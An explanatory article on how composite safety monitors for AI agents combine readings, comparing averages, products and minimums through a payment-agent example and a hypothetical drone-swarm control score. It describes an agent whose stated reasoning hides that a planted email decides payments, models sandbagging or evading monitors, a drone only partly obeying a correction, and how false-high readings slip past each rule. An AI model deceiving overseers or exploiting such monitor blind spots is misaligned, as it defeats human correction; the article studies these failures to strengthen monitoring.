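# Single-point failures and poorly observed inputs in composite safety monitors for AI systems

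## What is a composite safety monitor, and what makes one of its inputs poorly observed?

A composite safety monitor combines several readings about an AI system into one score or verdict and triggers an action based on the result. It can alert a human operator, restrict what the AI system may do, or stop it completely. Many recent designs monitor AI agents, which are language models that plan a task and carry it out with software tools such as email, databases or payment systems. An agent may misread the instruction, pick the wrong tool, or act on a document that an attacker has planted, and a monitor with a single measurement could miss many of these failures.

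When a monitor combines measurements into one score, that score can stay high even though one of the quantities behind it has failed. This can happen in two ways, which need different remedies, and terms from statistics and control engineering help to tell them apart.

### Composite monitors in practice

*Toward Standardized Cross-Vendor Agent Tool Trust Management in Autonomous Networks* (Sharma, Uttam and Kumar, 2026), a paper from the telecommunications company Ericsson, proposes a typical runtime design, a trust score for the tools that AI agents use to run mobile networks. A tool starts at 100 points and loses points for five kinds of evidence, including recommendations that stray from the approved configuration and access to equipment outside the tool's declared scope. In the paper's worked example, a faulty model update pushes a tool's recommendations 60% away from the baseline, and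 the tool loses 18 points at a weight of 0.3. It loses another 10 for worse network performance and 3 for a recorded anomaly, which leaves it at 69. This is just under the threshold of 70, so the management system moves the tool from "Trusted" to "Monitored". When the score later falls to 45, the system suspends the tool's right to change anything and leaves it with read-only access. The weights and thresholds are illustrative.

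Other monitors output a decision instead of a number. *NEXUS* (2026), a runtime monitor for tool-using agents, first computes three separate signals. Fixed rules check the agent's plan for policy violations, a second component checks the tool calls for risky values such as credentials, and a trained scorer estimates the risk of the whole plan. The monitor then applies a ranked list of conditions to turn the three signals into one decision. If the plan has several critical violations, the system blocks it outright. If it has exactly one, the system uses the risk estimate to decide whether to block the plan or ask the user to confirm it.

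Some safety monitors use only one signal. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) reports that one calibrated threshold on one proxy signal is a simple and effective live check on a language model, and leaves combining several signals to future work. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026) computes a composite safety score for twelve models "for readers who want one number", but this score is not a monitor because it only describes the models, and a low score triggers no action.

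### Why operators want one number

Composite indicators predate AI monitoring. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a manual for statisticians who compare countries, defines a composite indicator as a set of individual indicators compiled into one index on the basis of an underlying model. The advantages it lists apply to AI systems with little change. One figure is easier to interpret than many separate ones, supports decisions, and allows comparison over time.

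The most obvious reason to combine readings into one score is that a person who oversees many agents, each with ten readings, can hardly weigh them all. Nag, Sachita and colleagues (2026) give this reason in *AgentAudit* for combining ten scores of an agent's behaviour into one Composite Trust Score. *KYA* (2026), a trust layer for autonomous systems, sorts its headline score, where high means high risk, into named bands "for human consumption". Too many separate warnings can also lead to alarm fatigue, in which operators come to ignore them. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) list alarm fatigue among the operational risks of AI and expect better monitoring tools to reduce it.

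Automatic triggers are another reason to use a single score, because software that has to act within seconds can easily compare one value with a threshold. Under the default policy in *KYA*, a score between 85 and 100 holds the agent's action until someone explicitly approves it. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) ties five levels of response for military agents to one Control Quality Score. Sharma and colleagues prefer a plain weighted sum for this purpose because operators can see the penalty for each kind of evidence, add new kinds without rebuilding the formula, and adjust the weights to the setting. They concede that nonlinear models could capture correlations between the penalties, but consider transparency more important where several vendors must agree on how a score is calculated.

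Scores can be compared over time only if the scale stays fixed. The composite in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* rescales each sub-score so that the best of the twelve models gets 100. A score of 100 therefore means "best of this group", which is useful for ranking but would be a poor basis for an alarm.

The OECD handbook cites a dispute among statisticians between "aggregators" and "non-aggregators". Non-aggregators would publish the set of indicators without combining them into a single number, chiefly because they regard the weights as arbitrary. The objection has some force for AI monitors, since Nag and colleagues give the integrity of the instruction a weight of 0.15 and security a weight of 0.08, and describe these as defaults that still need empirical calibration. However, a monitor that has to act needs more than a list of readings. Somebody must decide in advance which combination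 of readings warrants a halt, and that decision is an aggregation rule even if nobody writes it as a formula.

### True state, reading and score

Suppose a company lets an AI agent pay its invoices. A monitor tracks five quantities, or inputs, each on a scale from 0 (failed) to 1 (safe).

| Input | What it should capture | Reading | True state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions respected | The agent uses only the accounts and functions open to it | 0.95 | 0.95 |
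| Output filter | Its messages and payment orders contain nothing forbidden | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Match with records | Its payments agree with invoices and purchase orders | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Response to human correction | It changes its behaviour when a person corrects it | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Consistency of stated reasoning | The reasons it writes down are the ones that drive its actions | 0.95 | 0.20 |

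The monitor averages the five inputs with equal weight and raises an alarm when the average falls below 0.75. Every reading is 0.95, so the score is also 0.95 and the payments go out. But the true value of the fifth input has fallen to 0.20. The agent writes that it pays suppliers in order of due date, while an instruction hidden in an old email determines whom it pays first. Each payment still matches a genuine invoice, so the other four inputs remain healthy for now.

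The true state of an input is its actual value, the reading is the value the monitor records for it, and the score is what the formula computes from the readings. People easily conflate these when they say that the agent's safety "is 0.95", which ignores the errors that can enter between the true state and the reading, and between the readings and the score. A reading is false-high if it shows an input as safer than it is, and false-low if it shows it as less safe.

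The gap between state and reading is widest where the monitor relies on judgement. For several of the inputs in *AgentAudit*, a second language model grades a record of the agent's run against a written rubric, so the reading is in effect that model's opinion. The framework gives each score a confidence value, based on how far fixed checks, text similarity and model judges agree, and does not merge these values into one. This sensibly allows for the fact that a reading may be wrong, although the methods can agree and still be wrong. The framework also grades the record only after the run has ended, so it could tell the company about a bad payment but could not stop it.

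### Observability, from yes or no to a matter of degree

Control engineers study the relation between measurements and true states under the name of observability, a concept that IEEE, the engineers' professional body, traces to work by Rudolf Kalman in 1960. In plain words, a system is observable if one can work out its state from the measurements. Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, defines the state as the least information about the past that suffices to predict the past's effect on the future. It is an abstract quantity that nobody can measure directly. What one can observe directly are the system's outputs. (An "input" in control theory is a force that acts on the system, whereas a monitor's input is a quantity that the monitor tracks.)

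When a system is not fully observable, part of it can change without affecting the measurements. Gilbert (1963), in *Controllability and Observability in Multivariable Control Systems*, warned that such a part may be unstable and may grow until it physically damages the system. The same problem arises in a simpler form with AI agents. If an attacker plants a malicious instruction and no harm follows, the agent may have recognized the attack and refused, or it may have failed to understand the task at all. A monitor that records only whether harm occurred gives the same reading in both cases. Nag and colleagues call the second case "safe by incompetence" and classify it separately, because such an agent has shown no real resistance to attack.

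For safety monitoring, how much a reading changes with the true state is more useful to know than whether it changes at all, since most readings respond at least a little. *Adversarial Observability and Performance Trade-offs in Optimal Control* (Fotiadis and Topcu, 2025) quantifies this for linear systems with the observability Gramian, a matrix *W* that measures how strongly each direction of the state affects the sensor readings over time. If the measurements contain white Gaussian noise of variance σ², any unbiased estimate of the initial state has a covariance of at least σ²*W*⁻¹, so its variance must be large in directions where *W* is small.

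For one input and one measurement, the bound implies that an unbiased estimate of the true state has a standard error of at least σ/*h*, where *h* is how far the reading moves when the true state moves by 1, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. With σ = 0.05 and *h* = 0.9, the minimum error is about 0.06, and the reading is a good guide to the true state. With the same noise and *h* = 0.05, the minimum error is 1.0, the full length of the scale. If the fifth input of the payment monitor had this low sensitivity, its fall from 0.95 to 0.20 would shift the reading by less than 0.04, which ordinary noise would hide.

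An average can hide poor observability too. Fotiadis and Topcu compare the trace of *W*, which measures average observability, with the trace of *W*⁻¹, which is sensitive to the directions that the sensors capture worst. As one direction becomes entirely unobservable, the trace of *W* stays finite while the trace of *W*⁻¹ grows without limit. Suppose four inputs have *h* = 0.9 and a fifth has *h* = 0.05, each measured once with the same noise. The fifth input contributes less than 0.1% of the trace of *W* but almost 99% of the trace of *W*⁻¹. It is the least observable input, meaning the one whose reading changes least when its true state changes.

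Their paper takes the perspective of the party being observed. The operator of an aircraft or satellite chooses a controller that makes the craft's state harder to reconstruct from an adversary's sensors. In simulations, observability drops while performance stays close to optimal. Because this happens without any change to the sensors, observability depends on the system's behaviour as well as the sensor. A monitor that tracks an agent's state well today may therefore track it poorly once the agent behaves differently. The result concerns linear systems with a deliberate operator and does not establish that AI agents reduce their own observability in this way.

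### Single-point failures of safety and of availability

A single-point failure is a fault in one component that alone can make the whole system fail. The standard remedy is redundancy, which Hendrycks and Mazeika describe as using similar components to remove single points of failure. For a monitor, however, "failure" has two meanings.

A monitor fails in its safety function when danger passes without an alarm. One falsely high reading can cause this if no other input registers the same danger. In the payment example, only the fifth input bears on the agent's actual reasons, so if its reading is wrong, no other input will warn the company. A monitor fails in availability when it stops a system that is working properly. If the accounting database goes offline and the record-matching input reads 0, payments may halt although the agent has done nothing wrong. Whether one low reading can halt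 the agent depends on the formula. No single input can do so under the equally weighted average, since four readings of 0.95 and one of 0 still average 0.76, but any of the five can under a rule that halts the agent on any low reading.

Protection against one kind of failure can weaken protection against the other. In the Ericsson proposal, a tool in the "Monitored" state must by default stay there for 24 hours before the system can restrict it, and if the tool recovers in that time, the restriction is cancelled. Sharma and colleagues include this delay so that a brief disturbance, such as planned maintenance, does not cut off a sound tool. But a tool whose score drops from 80 to 20 in one step also moves only to "Monitored" and keeps its operating rights for at least a day, which would be a long time in a payment system.

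### A hidden reading and a wrong reading

The fall of the fifth input to 0.20 can fail to trigger the alarm in two ways. In the first, the monitor records the fall correctly, but the formula hides it. Four inputs at 0.95 and one at 0.20 average 0.80, the same as five inputs at 0.80, and the alarm sounds in neither case. The monitor still holds the low reading, so an operator can find it in the list of readings, and a different formula could use it.

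Gilbert proved a similar result for control systems, that two observable systems can form an unobservable one when connected in series. In one of his examples, the first system's state shows in its own output, but the connection does not carry it through to the final output. An average of five numbers is not a dynamical system, so this is only an analogy, but it shows that good sensors do not guarantee an informative final result.

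Suppose the monitor wrongly records 0.95 for the fifth input, as in the table. The score depends only on the readings, so a healthy agent and a failed agent with the same readings will get the same score, whether the formula is an average, a minimum or a neural network. A stricter formula would not help, because only a better or additional measurement can distinguish the two agents.

Both faults appear among the drawbacks that the OECD handbook lists for composite indicators. An index may disguise serious failings in some dimensions, and it may lead to inappropriate policies if its builders ignore dimensions that are hard to measure. An omitted dimension is the extreme case of a poorly observed input, equivalent to a reading that never changes. The handbook links the first drawback to a lack of transparency in how the index is built. Transparency helps when the total hides a bad reading,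 since anyone can then check the individual values. It helps much less when a reading is wrong, because the individual values look as healthy as the total.

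## How can an average safety score stay high after one input has failed?

Each input contributes only a share of an average, so an input that fails completely can lower the score by no more than that share. The table applies four aggregation rules to the payment example, in which the fifth input, the consistency of the agent's stated reasoning, has fallen to 0.20 and the alarm sounds when the score is below 0.75. The geometric mean is the fifth root of the product of the five readings. The last column shows how low the fifth reading must fall to trigger the alarm when the other four are at 0.95.

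| Aggregation rule | Score with the fifth input read as 0.20 | Score with the fifth input misread as 0.95 | Fifth reading that triggers the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.80, no alarm | 0.95, no alarm | none, not even 0 |
| Geometric mean | 0.70, alarm | 0.95, no alarm | below 0.29 |
| Product | 0.16, alarm | 0.77, no alarm | below 0.92 |
| Minimum | 0.20, alarm | 0.95, no alarm | below 0.75 |

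When the reading is correct, the average lets the payments continue, while the other three rules stop them. When the reading is wrong, all four scores stay above 0.75 and the payments continue under every rule. A stricter rule therefore prevents compensation, in which healthy readings offset a low one, but it does not correct a wrong reading.

The product also needs its own threshold. It is only 0.77 when all five inputs are healthy, and adding a sixth healthy input at 0.95 would lower it to 0.74 and trigger a false alarm.

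### Compensation in composite indicators

The literature on composite indicators, including Mariani, Ciommi and Recchioni (2024), treats compensation as a known weakness of the arithmetic mean. In the payment monitor, the fifth input fell by 0.75 points, which lowered the average of the five inputs by 0.15, less than the healthy score's margin of 0.20.

The effect grows with the number of inputs. If the monitor had only three inputs, two at 0.95 and one at 0.20, the average would be 0.70 and the alarm would sound. With four inputs the same failure gives 0.76, and with ten it gives 0.88. With five or more inputs, no input can trigger the alarm by itself, even at zero. Adding more checks to an averaged score widens the monitor's coverage but makes the score less responsive to each check.

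*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026), a paper on evaluating general-purpose AI, distinguishes two assumptions behind any weighted sum. The first is commensurability, meaning that a gain of 0.05 represents the same amount of improvement on every component. Putting two scores on a scale from 0 to 1 does not establish this. The second is compensability, meaning that the trade-offs the sum permits are acceptable to its users. In the paper's example of legal work, a high score for quantitative reasoning does not make up for an untraceable citation. In the payment monitor, the second assumption fails more clearly than the first. Even if all five scales were comparable, good output filtering would not make it acceptable that a stranger's email determines whom the company pays.

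Country indices have had the same problem. Until 2010, the United Nations Development Programme calculated its Human Development Index as the arithmetic mean of three sub-indices for health, education and income. Since then it has used the geometric mean. A country with sub-indices of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 would score 0.70 under the old rule, the same as a country with 0.7 on all three. The geometric mean lowers the first country's score to 0.62 and leaves the second's at 0.70.

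The geometric mean reduces compensation but does not remove it. Mariani and colleagues show that power means, which include both means, are equivalent to a least-squares estimate on a transformed scale, and that compensation reappears on that scale. For the geometric mean the scale is logarithmic, so a reading that doubles offsets one that halves. Healthy safety readings are already close to 1 and cannot double, which limits the offset, but many healthy readings can still outweigh one failed reading. With nine inputs at 0.95 and one at 0.20, the geometric mean is 0.81, which is too high to trigger the alarm.

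*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) expresses the rules as one formula with an exponent *p*. The formula raises each score to the power *p*, averages the results, and takes the *p*-th root of that average as the composite. This gives the arithmetic mean at *p* = 1, the geometric mean in the limit as *p* approaches 0, and the harmonic mean at *p* = −1. As *p* falls towards minus infinity, the composite approaches the minimum score. For the payment monitor's correct readings, the arithmetic mean is 0.80, the geometric mean is 0.70, the harmonic mean is 0.54, and the minimum is 0.20.

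Fourati averaged ten published ability scores for OpenAI's GPT-5, which measure capability, not safety. The arithmetic mean is 58%, the geometric mean 16% and the harmonic mean 0%. Most of this drop comes from one ability, long-term memory storage, on which the model scored zero. A single zero would also make the geometric mean zero, so the calculation replaces the zero score with a floor of one in a million. A floor of one in a thousand would roughly double the 16%. Designers of monitors that multiply readings face the same choice whenever an input reads 0, and the composite may then depend more on the chosen floor than on the healthy inputs.

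### Why a larger weight does not remove the problem

Lonkar (2026) proves in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* that no choice of weights is enough to solve this problem, even if the most critical input gets a larger weight. The paper is about software that reads invoices and bank statements. Such software may transcribe almost every character correctly and still drop the minus sign from a payment.

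A weighted average can rank a system that fails completely on the dimension that matters most above one that does not. This holds for any two or more scores between 0 and 1, with positive weights that add up to 1. Let *w* be the weight of the critical dimension. System A scores 0 on that dimension and 1 on all the others, so its average is 1 − *w*. System B scores *b* on every dimension, so its average is *b*. System A ranks higher whenever *b* is above 0 and below 1 − *w*, and such a value always exists because *w* is less than 1.

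With the equal weights of the payment monitor, *w* is 0.20 and system A scores 0.80. A system B with 0.75 on every input scores 0.75 and ranks lower. A and B can also be the same agent, monitored on two different days. If four inputs improve from 0.75 to 1 while the fifth falls from 0.75 to 0, the composite rises by 0.05, and an operator who watches only the trend would see an improvement.

The proof shows that such pairs exist but not how often they occur. A larger weight makes them rarer and more extreme. At *w* = 0.9, system A scores only 0.10, so it outranks system B only if B is also in a very poor state. Lonkar therefore accepts using composite scores to rank systems that have already met their critical requirements in separate checks, but not to decide whether they have met them.

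### How current AI scores limit compensation

Designers of recent AI scores have dealt with this problem in different ways. *AgentCanary* (2026), a security test for autonomous agents, uses a weighted sum of outcome safety, awareness and usefulness, but gives outcome safety the dominant weight. In tasks where the danger comes from how the agent chooses to solve the problem, outcome safety has a weight of 1 and the other two scores are not counted. In other tasks, a useful agent can still make up part of the score it loses on safety.

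*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) excludes safety from its overall average because the average would barely fall if an agent behaved safely 99% of the time and caused a catastrophe in the remaining 1%. The paper instead treats any deterioration in safety as a breach of a separate hard constraint. AgentPex, a tool described in *Willful Disobedience* (2026), caps its weighted average at the lowest score among the critical checks.

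Nag and colleagues acknowledge in AgentAudit that a weighted average can stay high when one score shows a severe failure and the other nine are competent. Without a cap, an agent with a security score of 0 and full marks elsewhere would reach 92, because security has such a small weight. AgentAudit caps the Composite Trust Score at 30 if security, tool faithfulness (whether the agent reports what its tools returned) or execution integrity (whether the run followed the expected course) scores 29.9 or below out of 100.

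The cap works well when any of these three inputs fails completely, but it has two weaknesses. The first is that the composite drops sharply at the boundary. An agent with full marks elsewhere gets 94.4 if its security score is 30.0, but 30 if its security score is 29.9. That difference of a tenth of a point is far smaller than a language model can be expected to detect when it grades a transcript. The second weakness is that the cap ignores seven of the ten inputs. One of them is instruction integrity, which checks whether the agent is still working on the user's original request. The hidden email in the payment example would lower this score, but the score could fall to 0 and leave the composite at 85.

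Nag and colleagues tested five language models on nine tasks. Three of the 45 runs received composite scores of 90 or 91 even though the framework classified them as "unsafe compliance", meaning the agent understood a malicious instruction and carried it out. In one of these runs, Claude Sonnet 5 followed a malicious instruction hidden in an email and scored 91. GPT-5 scored 30 on the same task, although the framework classified its run as safe by incompetence.

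The other two runs may be mislabeled. They come from a trip-planning task that served as a harmless control, so it is unclear what malicious instruction the models could have obeyed. The evidence is also limited because each model attempted each task only once, and Claude Sonnet 5 graded all the runs, including its own.

The public dashboard described in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) shows both average and worst-case scores. It draws on 1,188 test items from 19 benchmarks, sorted under the four systemic risks in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The pipeline gives a model several altered versions of each item, for example with different wording, a different tone, or a realistic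 work scenario around it. The average view uses all the resulting scores, and the worst-case view keeps only the lowest score for each item.

All 18 models score between 14 and 37 points lower when judged by their worst case instead of their average. Google's Gemma 4 31B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B both average about 72, but their worst-case scores are 50 and 36, so two models with similar averages differ considerably in how consistently they behave. Part of the drop is arithmetical, since the lowest of several scores falls below their mean whenever the scores vary, even if only by chance. Some altered items may also have changed the question. A human rater found that 83% of a sample preserved the original harm, and an item's lowest score may come from a version that did not.

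The "worst case" view in this dashboard uses the lowest score within each item. The pipeline then averages these scores over all items in a risk category, and the overall scores in the dashboard's overview match the plain mean of the four categories. Anthropic's models, for example, have 85.7 for weapons and 59.8 for harmful manipulation, with an overall score of 73.5. A user who selects "worst case" to stop high scores from offsetting low ones therefore prevents this only within each item. Of 21 volunteers who explored the dashboard, 17 reported that they could tell which view they were looking at, but only 10 reported that they understood what the score does not represent.

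### Why a product of risk factors fails in the opposite way

In the table at the start of this section, where 1 means safe, the product was the rule that a low reading set off most easily. Many assessments score risk instead, so a high number means danger and multiplication has the opposite effect.

In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) calculate the risk that an AI system escapes human control as *M* × *C* × *E*, where *M* is misaligned motive (the pursuit of goals that people did not intend), *C* is the capability to cause harm, and *E* is the ability to evade monitoring. They multiply the factors because they reason that loss of control requires all three. A model with bad motives and great capability remains controllable if it cannot evade its monitors, and a model without much capability can do little harm even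 if it evades them easily.

Suppose *M* is 0.6, *C* is 0.8 and *E* is 0.5. The risk score, which is their product, is 0.24. If the evaluators measure *E* as 0.05, the score falls to 0.024, a tenth of its proper value, even though the other two measurements are high and correct. An average of the three factors would fall only from 0.63 to 0.48. The measurement of *E* is a false-high reading because it makes the system look safer than it is, even though the number is too low.

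Multiplying safety scores assumes that any single failure is enough to endanger the system. *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores* (2026) does this for a chain of two agents that each do part of a task. The final result depends on both agents, so the paper multiplies their scores of 0.913 and 0.906 to get about 0.83. Multiplying risk scores instead assumes that any single safe factor is enough to protect the system. Either assumption can be correct, but when risk scores are multiplied, one falsely low reading can make a dangerous system look safe. The reliability paper's safety score has the same weakness because it is 1 minus the product of violation probability and severity. An agent that breaks its constraints half the time at a severity of 0.8 has a safety score of 0.60, but the score rises to 0.99 if the evaluators put the severity at 0.02.

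Evasion is probably the hardest of the three factors to measure, since a model that evades monitoring well may also evade a test of evasion. One of its components is sandbagging, the deliberate concealment of ability. Huang and colleagues measure it by comparing a model's answers to prompts that indicate a monitored evaluation with its answers to prompts that indicate unmonitored use. A model that recognizes both situations as tests could behave identically in each and score close to zero. The 13 models in the study average only 0.18 for sandbagging but 0.71 for situational awareness, which includes spotting monitoring scripts among the files they work with. Huang and colleagues interpret the difference as a gap between noticing a monitor and acting against it. They may well be right, but successful concealment could also produce a low sandbagging score.

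The overall score has some protection against a single bad test because each factor is an average. *E* combines five components, so if evaluators underestimate one of them by 0.5, *E* falls by only 0.1. A drop from 0.5 to 0.05 would require errors across most of the five. This protection disappears when Huang and colleagues score a specific scenario, because they then represent each factor by the one component relevant to that scenario. Averaging within a factor also reintroduces compensation, since four harmless components can dilute a dangerous one.

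There is evidence that the product of the three factors tracks failures. Huang and colleagues ran the models through 400 simulated cases and counted a failure only when a model carried out the dangerous action and the monitor missed it. The models' overall scores, which range from 0.06 to 0.17, correlate with their average failure rates at 0.84. Across individual models and scenarios, the correlation is 0.57. These figures support combining the three factors, but they do not by themselves show that a product predicts failures better than a sum would. They also offer limited reassurance about concealment, because a model that behaved well whenever it believed it was being tested would have low scores and few failures, which fits the correlation.

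### When an average is the right rule

One good reason averages remain common is that they are stable. Suppose all five inputs of the payment monitor are healthy at 0.95 and each reading has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The errors partly cancel in the average, which has a standard deviation of about 0.02 and stays far above the threshold of 0.75. The product of the readings has a standard deviation of about 0.09 and would fall below the same threshold in roughly 40% of measurements, stopping payments so often that the company would soon switch the monitor off.

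Averages can also rank models that stricter comparisons leave unranked. *Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores* (Steinle, 2025) compares language models on several dimensions of trustworthiness, such as privacy, fairness and robustness. One way to stop a high score on one dimension from offsetting a low score on another is to discard a model only if another is at least as good on every dimension and better on at least one. This rule never eliminated more than half of the candidates. The paper's method instead draws many sets of weights at random, calculates each model's weighted sum under each set, and picks the model that wins most often, which always yields one winner. The result depends on what the user values. In one example, GPT-4 came first when the weights favoured robustness, and Llama 2 came first when the weights were equal.

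Nardo, Saisana and colleagues (2008) wrote the OECD handbook for country indices, whose original purpose was ranking. If one strength offsets a weakness and a country ranks slightly too high, the error is tolerable. But a safety monitor is used to decide whether a particular agent may continue, and there the same error would let a failed agent proceed.

Averaging is most clearly justified when the inputs can substitute for one another. Steinle considers it reasonable to average results from several datasets that measure the same narrow characteristic, because each result is an imperfect measurement of the same quantity. Different properties can sometimes substitute for each other too. Emmerson and colleagues let users of their dashboard combine a model's safety score with its lack of capability in a weighted geometric mean, on the view that poor behaviour poses less risk in a weak model than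 in a strong one. By contrast, Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, set out three conditions for justified reliance on an AI system's output and call them "jointly necessary and non-fungible", so success on two cannot make up for failure on the third.

In the payment monitor, averaging is therefore safer within an input than across inputs. If three graders independently assess whether the agent's stated reasons match its actions, their average grade is likely to be more accurate than any single grade. Averaging that grade with the output filter's score would assume that clean messages can make up for dishonest reasons, and nothing about the payment system supports that assumption.

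## Does taking the lowest input instead of the average solve the problem?

A monitor can use its lowest reading, instead of the average, as the score. Healthy inputs then cannot offset a failed one. However, the score still depends on correct readings, and it becomes more sensitive to noise and deliberate interference. The Control Quality Score, which Sahoo proposes for military AI agents, is a useful test case because it includes a formula for each input, a fixed response to each score level, and a worked example.

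### Six inputs and five levels of response

The Control Quality Score rates how well people control an agent or group of agents at a given moment. It is the minimum of six inputs, each covering one way people can lose control.

| Input | Formula | Alert below |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretation | 1 − the average distance in meaning between instructions as the operator intended them and as the agent understood them | 0.7 |
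| Correction | (actual change in behaviour ÷ intended change) ÷ target ratio, at most 1 | 0.6 |
| Belief | 1 − (largest gap between the agent's and the operator's confidence in any monitored assessment ÷ maximum gap), at least 0 | 0.6 |
| Irreversibility budget | 1 − (irreversible effects so far ÷ budget set by the commander), at least 0 | 0.3 |
| Synchronization | 1 − (time since the last confirmed briefing ÷ maximum time), at least 0 | 0.5 |
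| Swarm coherence | agents that respond correctly and follow their orders ÷ all agents | 0.7 |

When the score is above 0.8, the mission continues normally. Between 0.6 and 0.8 (Elevated Monitoring), operators check on the agents more often. Between 0.4 and 0.6 (Restricted Autonomy), the agents may take only reversible actions, and their irreversibility budget is frozen. Between 0.2 and 0.4 (Minimal Autonomy), they may only hold position and protect themselves, with explicit authorization for each action. Below 0.2, they enter a Safe State, for example by returning to base or powering down. Software outside the agents enforces these limits, so the agents cannot use their own reasoning to bypass them.

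### A hypothetical drone mission

Sahoo illustrates the score with a worked scenario in which eight surveillance drones watch a contested river crossing. The readings are invented to show how the parts of the framework fit together, so they are not evidence that real sensors would produce such readings.

At minute 23, an adversary feeds in false sensor data that suggests a valuable target near the crossing, and three drones accept it. The score falls to 0.64, and the commander increases the number of checks. At minute 28, the commander orders the drones to disregard the target. Two of the three comply. The third acknowledges the order but moves only 40% of its sensor time elsewhere. The score falls to 0.58, which limits all the drones to reversible actions. At minute 33, the commander resets the beliefs that the third drone had formed from the false data, and by minute 45 the mission is back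 to normal.

The last column of the table adds the plain average of the six readings for comparison. Sahoo does not give the individual readings for minute 45.

| Minute | Interpretation | Correction | Belief | Budget | Synchronization | Swarm | Score (minimum) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| 23 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 1.0 | 0.64 | 0.87 |
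| 28 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 1.0 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| 33 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 1.0 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| 45 | – | – | – | – | – | – | 0.86 | – |

The minimum does better than the average here. With the same response levels, an average would have stayed in the normal range at minute 23, when three drones were already acting on false data. At minute 28 it would have triggered closer monitoring but no restrictions on the drones.

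### When the lowest reading is wrong

If the monitor misreads the belief input at minute 28 as 0.95 instead of 0.58, the lowest reading becomes the correction input at 0.67, and the response is Elevated Monitoring, one level milder than it should be. The same error at minute 23 would be worse, because the score would be 0.85 instead of 0.64. The mission would continue normally, and the commander would not get the early warning.

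In both cases the score rises to the second-lowest reading. An input that wrongly reads high has no effect on the minimum, so the monitor can detect the problem only if another input happens to read low because of it. At minute 28 one did, because the drone's false belief also made it resist the order, but in the payment example the other four inputs were at 0.95.

AgentPex, which checks agents' records and caps its average at the lowest critical score, shows the same limit with real data. One of its critical checks, the output check, tests whether an agent's messages followed the rules in its instructions. *Willful Disobedience* reports that this check scored below 65 out of 100 in only 48% of failed runs on customer-service tasks. The check measures compliance rather than success, so it is not expected to catch every failure. But the conversation record does not reliably show some failures,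 especially wrong database entries, and a cap has no effect on a failure that no critical check registers.

The minimum score of 0.58 at minute 28 is the belief input alone, so it does not reflect the "compound effect" of two degraded inputs, contrary to Sahoo's claim. The score would have been the same if the correction input had stayed at 0.90. The product of the six readings does depend on both inputs. It would have been 0.20 at minute 28, compared with 0.27 if the correction input had stayed at 0.90.

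Taking the lowest input avoids counting one failure twice when it affects two inputs. *Willful Disobedience* describes how this double counting can happen in AgentPex. A rule against writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message may end up in two separate checks, so one breach lowers both scores. But because the minimum uses only one input, it also leaves out a second, separate failure. Operators would notice that failure only on the display of individual inputs, or after they had repaired the first.

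### How scaling decides which input is lowest

A minimum has no weights, but the scale of each input has a similar effect because it determines which reading is lowest. The correction input in the drone scenario is an example. At minute 28, the drone makes 40% of the intended change. Sahoo records this ratio of 0.4 as 0.67, which implies a target of 0.6. The ratios at minutes 0 and 33, 0.92 and 0.88, enter the score unchanged, which implies a target of 1. With a target of 0.6, both would count as 1.

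If the target were 1 throughout, the correction input would be 0.40 at minute 28 and would set the score. That is the lowest score that still allows Restricted Autonomy, so any further drop would put the drones under Minimal Autonomy. Misreading the belief input would no longer affect the score. Sahoo describes both inputs as below their alert thresholds at this point, but this is true of the correction input only if its value is 0.40, because 0.67 is above its threshold of 0.6.

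The irreversibility budget raises a different problem, because agents are supposed to spend it. When a drone has used 20% of its budget, the score drops to 0.8. Once it has used more than 40%, the score is below 0.6 and the framework freezes the rest of the budget. The alert for this input sounds only below 0.3, when more than 70% is gone, so gradual spending would never trigger it. The different alert thresholds suggest that a budget reading of 0.5 is much less worrying than an interpretation reading of 0.5, but the minimum treats them as equal.

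Two of the scenario's readings also do not fit their formulas. The budget input is 0.71 at minute 33, and it tracks a running total that cannot fall. For the score to reach 0.86 at minute 45, the commander would have to roughly double the budget or reset the total. The framework allows commanders to replenish a budget, but the scenario does not mention anyone doing so. Without replenishment, the score could not exceed 0.71, and the mission would have remained under Elevated Monitoring.

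The other is swarm coherence, which is still 1.0 at minute 28 even though one of the eight drones is not following its orders. By its definition, it should be 0.88. The error doesn't affect the score because the belief input is lower. Taking the minimum can therefore hide a falsely high reading as long as another input is lower.

### Inputs that software can count and inputs that someone must judge

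Some of the six inputs are much easier to observe than others. Measuring synchronization requires only a clock, and tracking the irreversibility budget requires a list of the agent's tool calls and a fixed irreversibility value for each type of call. Software outside the agent can keep both records. In Sahoo's framework, the agent keeps the running total itself, but a total kept by a gateway that every tool call must pass through would be harder for a faulty agent to corrupt.

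Even an exact count may miss what matters. People have to decide how irreversible each type of action is, and the clock records when the last briefing took place but not whether the agent wrote it accurately. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compared agents' reports with the logs of 5,115 sessions and found that the average report mentioned only 9.4% of the actions. An operator may therefore learn little from a briefing that resets the clock, although the low percentage does not show that the reports were misleading, since a short report has to leave most actions out.

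Outside observers can measure only part of the correction input. They can measure how a drone divides its sensor time, but someone has to specify how much change the order called for. The formula also compares only the sizes of the actual and ordered changes, so a drone that changes its behaviour by the right amount in the wrong direction would score 1.

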